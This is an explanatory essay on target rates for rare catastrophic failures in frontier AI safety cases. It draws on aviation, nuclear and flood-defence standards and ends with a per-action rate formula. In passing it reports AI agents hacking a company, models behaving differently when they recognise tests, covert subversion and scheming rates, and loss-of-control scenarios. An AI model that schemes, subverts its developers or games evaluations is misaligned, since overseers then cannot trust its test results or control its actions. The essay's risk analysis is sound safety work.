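# Target Rates for Rare Catastrophic Failures in AI Safety Cases, and Whether Tail Extrapolation Can Support Them

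## Safety cases and failures too rare to see in testing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars write them before major decisions, such as whether to build a system or put it into service. AI companies, governments and academics have more recently taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the failures they worry about are catastrophic, meaning so harmful that even one is unacceptable. A developer has to set a maximum acceptable rate for such a failure in advance, and that rate is usually far lower than testing can show directly. It is an open question whether statistics can support claims about rates that low, and in particular whether a curve fitted to the worst test results can be trusted beyond the range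 of those results.

Safety cases came out of industrial accidents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, who has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and convince a reviewer that it is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accordingly describe the argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as "defensible" as well as structured.

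### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate these parts with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary, widely available AI model, but they don't claim that the sketch would be sound.

The objectives are the safety requirements that the developer commits to meeting. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. An objective has to specify an outcome, as this one does, so "We tested the model with the best available methods" wouldn't qualify because it describes a process. The developer also has to define the event, and the definition can vary. Elsewhere in the same paper, Buhl and colleagues illustrate catastrophic harm with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

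The arguments form a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. The sketch relies on an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, because it lacks a specified set of dangerous capabilities. The developer states how confident it is in each claim.

The evidence supporting the claims here includes expert consultation on which capabilities matter, test results, reports from outside testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.

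The scope sets the conditions under which all this holds. Anyone with a free online account can use the imaginary model, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer builds in a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software wrapped around a model), and has to write a new case once improvements exceed it. Scope matters a great deal for rare failures because opening a model to free accounts changes how many queries it receives and what kinds of people send them.

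However, none of the evidence listed in the sketch yields the very low rate in its objective. Capability tests can make it plausible that a model is too weak to kill 1,000 people, but the sketch has no step from there to a rate of 10⁻⁷ a year.

### Why a catastrophe needs a rate

A developer can deal with everyday failures by releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and repairing it. This doesn't work for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable. Nor can anyone show that such a failure will never happen. In its outlines of AI safety cases, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and proposes that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

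A target rate also helps reviewers judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If 1,000 test conversations pass without incident, that is ample evidence when the tolerated rate is one failure in a hundred conversations, but close to worthless when it is one in a billion. A reviewer who has only the words "safe enough" can't tell whether those tests suffice. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge an old complaint that a good safety case is so hard to write and review that a bad one can give false assurance. A stated rate makes some bad arguments easier to catch, but it can also make a weak argument look more precise than its evidence justifies, which is a reason to ask where each number came from.

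Many safety cases could be made without a numerical risk threshold. Buhl and colleagues mention such a threshold only as one example of an objective, and they count it as an advantage that developers can use safety cases to defend judgements, such as whether safeguards are sufficient. How much a case relies on a failure rate depends on the kind of argument it makes. An inability argument is about what a model can do. For models with much more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue that safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. Both are claims about how often failures happen, because safeguards sometimes fail and a model that behaves well in nearly every conversation may still misbehave in one.

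### Exposure, rate, probability, confidence, tail

Five terms recur in any argument about frequency, and an imaginary assistant that answers a million queries a day will do to illustrate them.

*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. For this assistant, it is 365 million queries a year. Exposure can also be counted in actions, such as sending an email or running a command. If the assistant takes 20 actions per query and any one of them could do the damage, its exposure is 7.3 billion actions a year.

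The *rate* is the number of failures per unit of exposure, so the unit has to be stated. One failure in ten million queries is a rate of 10⁻⁷ per query, which at this exposure means about 36 failures a year. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is also 10⁻⁷, but per year, which makes it hundreds of millions of times stricter.

The *probability over a period* is the chance of at least one failure in that period. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even at a failure rate of one in a billion per query, a deployment that handles 365 million queries in a year has about a 31% chance of at least one failure that year.

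*Confidence* is how well the evidence supports a claim about the failure rate. If 3,000 randomly drawn test queries produce no failure, they support 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, but only about 63% confidence that it is below one in 3,000. A claim about a rare failure therefore needs both a rate and a confidence level, because a developer can always make one look better by making the other worse.

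Developers also speak of confidence in claims that random sampling cannot settle, such as the claim that a model lacks some ability. Confidence here means degree of belief, and even a small doubt can put the estimated risk far above a strict target. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that its model could not cause a 1,000-death event, and that if the developer is wrong, the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 a year. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵ a year, which is a hundred times the limit in the sketch.

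The *tail* of a distribution is its far end, where the rare and extreme values lie. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies the idea to elicitation probabilities. A model samples its output at random, so it can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces a specified behaviour when given that query. Suppose that nearly all of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities below one in a million, but a handful reach one in 5,000. That handful belongs to the tail, as do any worse queries that real users will send but the test set does not contain.

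### The gap in scale

Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a deployment that answers a billion queries will produce it about 1,000 times.

Even a much larger test would probably miss the failure. The chance of seeing it is 1% with 10,000 queries and still under 10% with 100,000. Targets set per year are even harder to check. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ a year, the average wait for one event is ten million years, so a first year in service without a failure is almost no evidence that the system meets the target. A developer who deploys the model and waits for the missing evidence has already taken the risk that the safety case was meant to assess.

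Testers can also search for failures by optimising prompts until the model misbehaves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that this search can turn up behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice, and that it can miss real ones because testers searched the wrong kind of input or because the optimisation stopped short of the worst case. A more basic limitation is that finding a failure proves it is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary use would trigger it.

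That leaves two ways to put a number on failures that a plain test is too small to show.

A *measurement-based estimate* uses only quantities measured on sampled cases. The analyst can count failures, sample where failures are more common and reweight the result, or multiply measured conditional probabilities (how often step one goes wrong, then how often step two goes wrong given that step one did). Anyone who relies on the estimate must assume that the sampling reached every important route to failure, and that the weights or probabilities used to estimate the failure rate in real use are correct.

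In a *fitted-tail extrapolation*, the analyst uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to fit a curve to the most extreme observations and estimate values beyond the largest one. Anyone relying on the estimate must assume that the test queries represent those in deployment, and that the worst test queries already follow the pattern that holds for more extreme ones.

Measurement, like extrapolation, needs test queries that represent real ones, because even a careful count on the wrong population gives the wrong failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, in the hope that for many risks past queries resemble future ones. That seems reasonable for a chatbot whose users keep asking much the same things. The hope is weaker for a model with new abilities, or with access to tools that its predecessor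 lacked, because those changes bring new kinds of request. Only extrapolation also requires the observed pattern to continue further into the tail, which is harder to check because the data that would settle it are by definition missing. The paper's list of remaining improvements includes a test of whether the evaluation set captures the tail and uncertainty estimates for the forecasts.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

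OpenAI took up safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after its AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

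Many of the company's requirements for the safety case concern who can challenge it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines by the journalist 卜, reports that a different team member must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound, and the company must have a plan ready to pause the affected runs if a new problem undermines it.

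These checks on reasoning are sensible, but they don't specify what the reasoning has to establish. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a numerical failure rate among the guidelines. The Indian Express does mention blocking thresholds tied to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These thresholds don't set a tolerated rate of catastrophe, but they matter for any estimate of one, because test results are a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use if it behaves differently in tests. The newspaper adds that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, where most users encounter a model.

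The closest thing to a total for the remaining risk may be the heading "Residual risk completeness" in the guidelines. The blogger thezvi includes it in a summary of them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and worries about "the enumeration pattern". The worry is fair if completeness means a complete list, because adding up the listed risks gives no bound on risks nobody thought to list. The blogger calls the whole a good aspirational list, but doubts that carrying out all of it would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

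By November the aspiration had become a procedure, at least in name. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (behaviour in line with what people intend) throughout training. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches outside customers. At each stage OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This standard relies on judgement and specifies no failure rate. The figures in IT之家's news summary of the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, are operational times: 35 seconds to halt a model's output after a stop command, and an 11-day suspension of training and evaluation after a security lapse in September. The summary may have left out other figures,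 but it would probably have included a published tolerance for catastrophe.

OpenAI's November safety case relies on layers of protection, so that if one fails, others limit the harm. Layers could in principle support a very low failure rate, but only with measurements of how often they fail together. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if their misses are unrelated, but one in 1,000 if the same attacks beat both. Calling the combination sufficient doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

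Outside assessors may supply some of the missing evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, whose work it says will complement its safety cases, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will assess claims that include "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." That claim amounts to a count of zero attempts, which bounds the rate only if the amount of use is stated alongside it. The upper bound from zero attempts in ten thousand sessions would be a thousand times higher than the bound from zero attempts in ten million.

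## Choosing how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate

The top-level target is the highest probability of catastrophe that a safety case may leave in place over a year or a whole deployment. Testing cannot determine this target, because it is a decision about how much danger people should have to live with. Other dangerous industries have had to make the same decision, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found three main methods: looking at the risks people accept in ordinary life, copying another industry, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry. Aviation, nuclear power and Dutch flood defence are more useful to study, because their targets come with derivations.

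### Aviation: no worse than past aircraft

In the US, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. Regulators worked this out from the accident record. Past airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so serious accidents caused by systems should happen at most once in ten million hours:

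10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Nobody could check a design against that total without first analysing all its systems together. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could bring it down, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The accident rate and the tenth came from observation, but the 100 is a round number that regulators admit in their guidance is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause serious accidents as often as all causes combined did in past aircraft. Aviation can tolerate this weakness partly because designers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

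An AI developer could easily copy the arithmetic, but a "no worse than before" target needs a historical baseline, and frontier AI has no long record of catastrophes to provide one. Records of other disasters, such as pandemics, wouldn't help much, because an AI system that was "no worse" than pandemics could double the total danger.

### Nuclear power: a small addition to everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started instead from the risks people already face. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add at most 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident, and at most 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. An average American then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals come to:

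- prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year
- cancer death: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

Designing a reactor to meet a limit on a neighbour's chance of cancer is hard, because that chance also depends on factors such as the wind and the speed of an evacuation. The Commission therefore uses substitute targets that depend more directly on the reactor. Damage to the reactor core should happen at most once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴), and a large release of radioactivity before people can get away should happen at most once in 100,000 (10⁻⁵).

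Whether the substitutes are strict enough depends on how likely an accident is to kill a neighbour. At a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, the cancer goal is met as long as core damage gives an average neighbour less than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer (2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴). At a release frequency of 10⁻⁵, the goal for prompt deaths is met as long as a release gives a neighbour less than a 5% chance of dying promptly. The substitutes are therefore only as reliable as the model used to estimate these chances.

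Koessler and colleagues point out that the Commission uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements. They think AI could follow this example, with a tolerated level of risk determining the general rules even if nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk of each model.

### Dutch flood defence: a minimum for everyone, and more for crowds

A flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The country's current standards, which took effect in 2017, begin with a minimum level of protection. By 2050, nobody living behind a dike or dune should have more than a one in 100,000 chance per year (10⁻⁵) of dying in a flood. To turn this into a standard for a dike, engineers work backwards:

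tolerable flood probability = 10⁻⁵ ÷ (chance of death for a person caught in the flood × share of people who don't leave in time).

Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people it caught, and half the residents would leave in time. To keep each resident's annual risk of death at or below 10⁻⁵, the dike's annual probability of failure can be at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.002, or once in 500 years.

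The government sets a stricter standard where a flood would kill many people at once, or where a cost-benefit analysis shows that stronger dikes are worth the money, so standards for most stretches of dike range from one in 300 to one in 100,000 per year. The individual minimum stops the government from abandoning a thinly populated area because protecting it is poor value. The stricter standards account for the harm of losing a city, which any one resident's risk understates. An AI target would also need to consider both individual risk and total harm, since a catastrophe could kill millions even if the risk to each person were tiny.

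### Events too rare to analyse

A target limits the total risk, while a cut-off rate determines which events an analyst may leave out when estimating that total. For example, US rules for the proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada exclude events with less than one chance in 100 million (10⁻⁸) of occurring per year.

The cut-off was originally one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or one in 100 million per year. Regulators later extended the assessment period to a million years but kept the annual rate, so an event right at the cut-off now has about a 1% chance of happening during the period, a hundred times the original chance. A cut-off therefore needs a stated period as well as a rate.

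At Yucca Mountain, volcanologists' average estimate of the chance that magma would reach the repository was between one and two in 100 million per year. This was just above the cut-off, so the Department of Energy had to model an eruption. A slightly lower average would have let it leave volcanoes out, even though the experts' individual estimates fell on both sides of the cut-off.

An equivalent for AI would need a rule against splitting scenarios, because an analyst could divide "the model helps someone to build a biological weapon" into dozens of pathogens and methods until each one fell below the cut-off. It would also need a limit on the combined probability of everything excluded. If the target were 10⁻⁷ per year, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, fifty excluded categories at just under 10⁻⁸ each could add up to nearly five times the target.

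The harder problem is justifying the exclusion of an event from a safety case. Geologists can date old eruptions near Yucca Mountain, and the chance of another doesn't depend on what the safety case leaves out. But people who want to misuse a model may look for the route its developer ignored. A developer can plausibly exclude an event because the model lacks an ability the event requires, but the fact that nobody has thought of a way to cause it doesn't establish a rate of 10⁻⁸. Until AI developers can estimate such rates, it would be safer to base each exclusion on a stated reason that outsiders can challenge.

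### What AI companies set instead

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Evaluators can test for this kind of ability. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm. That probability depends on what the model can do, but also on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get access to the model and how well society can defend itself.

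Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that the risk estimates they require are too unreliable. They recommend that companies define how much risk they will tolerate, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To set a capability threshold from the risk limit, a company would model the steps from a capability to a harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk exceeds the limit.

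This is sensible, but it moves the unreliable estimate from the decision about a particular model to the earlier decision about where to put the threshold. The company can then make the estimate more slowly, and outsiders can examine it before a product launch depends on it. The threshold should also be well below the danger point. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to cover later improvements in a model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Companies' frameworks often omit this margin.

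Feakins and colleagues compare the companies' levels with safety integrity levels, the grades of reliability that engineers assign to protective equipment. Engineers assess the risk first and derive the required grade from it. AI companies have adopted the grades, but largely without first assessing the risk.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from established risk management. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with only 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

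Meta did well mainly because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI quantifies the harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) because it says its thresholds there are exploratory. No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability or documented how it chose its tolerance.

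The percentages deserve some caution. The researchers judged published commitments, so a company with a good internal target would still score badly, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some passages differently. The absence of any stated probability matters more here and is easier to verify than a score of 16% or 22%.

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 goes a little further. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The section on accepting risk doesn't specify an acceptable probability. The framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the earlier framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,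 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI explains that the newer document follows legal definitions. A target of 10⁻⁷ per year would be much stricter under the newer definition, because many more events would count against it.

### Measuring only the increase

Many developers avoid the question of total risk by estimating marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. These would happen without chatbots, so it would be odd to attribute all of them to a model. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

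A limit on the risk a new model may add depends on the baseline used for comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model may add 10⁻⁵ per year to the risk of the riskiest model already available, ten releases could bring the total to 10⁻⁴ per year without any release exceeding the limit. Competition makes this worse, since a company can excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Koessler and colleagues worry about developers acting recklessly partly because they expect others to do the same.

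European transport has a related rule that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But a railway usually has a long record that provides a fairly stable baseline, while an AI company may replace its baseline several times a year. Marginal risk could work if the baseline were fixed, for example as the world before a stated date, and the sum of all increases since then were limited. That limit would itself be a top-level target, so marginal risk can be used to measure against a target but can't replace one. For new dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, the baseline is close to zero, so the increase is almost the whole risk.

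### Numbers that AI could borrow

Numerical proposals for AI are scarce. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of 10⁻⁷ per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, but they don't derive it. Koessler and colleagues describe how to choose a number but don't choose one.

Their review does let us compare 10⁻⁷ with limits in other industries, which run from about 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹¹ per year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK's Health and Safety Commission considered 10⁻⁴ unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office considered even 10⁻⁹ unacceptable, and 10⁻¹¹ acceptable. The sketch's figure is therefore a tenth of the rate the British commission accepted and 100 times a rate the Swiss office rejected. Because these limits differ so much, copying one from another industry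 does little to settle what the target for AI should be.

A developer also has to say which companies, what period and which kinds of catastrophe its target covers. Ten companies that each met a target of 10⁻⁷ would together allow a risk of 10⁻⁶. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months might suit the business cycle, but someone who used a model to help develop a biological weapon might need several years, and the harm would then fall outside the period. The total also has to include different kinds of catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to judge each kind separately and rarely explain how they would combine them. A model could pass separate tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and still exceed the limit for catastrophe as a whole.

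Cost-benefit analysis could in theory produce a tolerable level of risk specific to AI. Maritime regulators have tried something similar, taking the ratio of deaths to economic benefit in aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying it to shipping. But revenue would be a poor measure of what AI might contribute to science, and the harms are no easier to price. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high uncertainty and public stakes.

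### OpenAI's call for shared thresholds

In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026 and signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, OpenAI asked the whole industry to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could change as safeguards improved.

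OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it throughout training and it gives a continuous number. But it measures general ability and doesn't directly measure harm. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported on 1 December, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. Outsiders can't yet verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code, and OpenAI's proposal leaves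 enforcement open.

The proposal would set a shared capability threshold, but the accounts by Anews and InfoCom don't mention a tolerated probability of catastrophe. Companies would still need to define "sufficient" safeguards. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous actions might be sufficient if the model attempts one a century, but far from sufficient if it attempts a thousand a day. Agreement between companies would still help with the competitive problem. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September was costly, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind.

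### Fixing the number before seeing the evidence

There is good reason to choose a target before anyone knows the test results. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent the money and may have announced a date. If the estimate comes out at 10⁻⁵ and nobody has written down a limit, that figure will start to look reasonable. A published target also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes its standards.

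One objection to setting a target is that a company that can't change the limit has more reason to produce a low risk estimate. It has plenty of room to do so when the estimate depends on expert judgement or on a curve extrapolated beyond the data. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, and asking different experts about different steps so that no one expert controls the final figure. A strict target would add nothing to the safety of a deployment if the developer could adjust the estimation method to meet it, so the developer should also fix the method in advance.

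People may also learn something that makes the original number look wrong, for instance that a model's benefits are much larger than anyone expected. The remedy is to allow changes, but only between decisions and with a published reason. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed rules, because safety cases developed under regulation that sets goals and leaves the means flexible. A numerical target is compatible with that tradition because it fixes the goal but lets the developer choose how to argue that the system meets it.

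### When the worst outcome has no obvious limit

Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a target of 10⁻⁹ would look no better than one of 10⁻².

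If the loss from a catastrophe is infinite, then holding a model back also carries an infinite expected loss, provided there is any chance that doing so leads to catastrophe by another route. The expected-loss calculation therefore can't rank the options. That is a reason not to assign catastrophe an infinite loss, but a 1% chance of extinction is still less tolerable than a one in a billion chance.

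One way around the problem is to consider the risk to each person separately. An event that kills everyone with probability p per year adds p to each person's annual risk of death, however one values the human species. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use an individual limit of 10⁻⁶ per year. The US nuclear safety goal for prompt deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the Dutch minimum standard for flood protection allows 10⁻⁵. An annual extinction risk of 10⁻⁴ would exceed all three, so existing standards do set an upper limit on the target.

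They don't specify how far below the ceiling it should be. One simple rule keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so an event that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as likely. The table applies this rule to the British and Swiss limits for a world of eight billion people.

| Existing limit | Yearly probability for 1,000 deaths | Scaled to 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK transport, unacceptable above | 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ |
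| UK transport, acceptable below | 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Swiss installations, unacceptable above | 10⁻⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Swiss installations, acceptable below | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Counting future generations would lower the figures further, and large benefits to the people at risk could raise them. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure is not a practical requirement. The table shows that accounting for severity leaves an enormous range of defensible targets, all far below the risks someone might accept by instinct. The range is much narrower for a catastrophe of a defined size, such as 1,000 deaths, which is a good reason to set separate targets in a safety case for different sizes of harm.

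### As low as reasonably practicable

Feakins and colleagues suggest that requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) eases the problem of infinite severity. Under ALARP, whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. British safety regulation usually applies this principle between two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Between those limits, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

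Keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) has advantages for AI. Developers can often tell that a second monitor would catch more dangerous actions even if they don't know the absolute rate of catastrophe. ALARP also discourages companies from stopping work as soon as they reach their target. But it doesn't solve the problem of infinite severity, because it requires someone to put a finite value on the harm. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, so no cost is disproportionate and the developer can never stop adding safeguards.

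Without an upper limit on risk, a very dangerous system can also pass ALARP because making it safer is difficult. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and its developer has already used every known safeguard. The risk is as low as practicable but still far too high. A company might also count losing its lead over competitors among the drawbacks of a safeguard, and could then call almost any delay disproportionate. ALARP therefore supplements a target, and should apply below a limit that the developer may not exceed, however hard it is to meet.

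### Who may set a risk that others bear

Feakins and colleagues write that in ordinary safety engineering, regulators, users and developers need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate, and a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept a particular risk or spend more on reducing it. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research used a technique that cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. This arrangement works tolerably well when the people who accept a risk are also exposed to it or can refuse it, but people who have never used the model can neither accept the risk nor refuse it.

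Companies also have an incentive to set a lenient limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that they may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI, though they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

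OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). InfoCom reports that the company said in its November proposal that society must decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Someone would still have to decide what probability of catastrophe capability-based requirements should allow. If legislators don't, companies will decide it implicitly every time they release a model.

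A regulator with the legitimacy to set a limit may still lack the necessary knowledge. Developers know most about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and weak points in national defences. It would be reasonable for public authorities to define the catastrophe and set the tolerated probability after public consultation, for developers to estimate the risk, and for independent assessors to check the estimate. Many of the people at risk would still have no say. A US agency can answer to Americans for a dam or a reactor, but a model released in California could help cause deaths in any country, including those whose governments had no part in choosing the limit.

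## Converting the tolerated risk into a failure rate per action

A tolerated risk of catastrophe covers a whole deployment, but developers test and monitor a model one action at a time. To convert the tolerated risk into a per-action target, a developer defines the event, chooses a unit of exposure, forecasts the total exposure, divides the tolerated risk among possible causes, and allows for safeguards that would stop a harmful action. The target is the highest failure rate per action that keeps the deployment within the tolerated risk.

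### What to count

The claim "the model won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague for anyone to count how often it fails. *Safety Cases* (2024), which adapts to AI an engineering method for analysing failures, recommends that developers first describe the system and its setting, then replace the general claim with specific ones. One example is that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) won't leave the server, since a reviewer can check whether they have.

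The unit of exposure is partly a choice. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident rates can be measured per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and prefers hours. Hours suit an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) less well, because it may take thousands of actions in one hour and none in the next. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses as its unit a single action with a side effect that the software running the agent can't undo by itself. This works well for a catastrophe caused by one bad command, but less well for harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

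The forecast then has to cover all use of the model. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on system safety, defines a failure rate as the number of failures predicted over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. The equivalent for AI would include every copy of the model for as long as the approval lasts.

### The formula

Let R be the tolerated risk, N the number of actions and p the chance that any one action causes the catastrophe. If p is the same for every action and failures are independent, setting the chance of at least one failure equal to R gives:

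1 − (1 − p)^N = R

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N)

For small R this is roughly R/N. The approximation is too strict by about 0.05% when R is one in 1,000 and about 5% when R is one in ten.

As an illustration, with figures invented for the purpose, suppose a developer tolerates a risk of one in 1,000 over 100 million actions:

p ≈ 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁻¹¹

The model may cause the catastrophe at most once in 100 billion actions.

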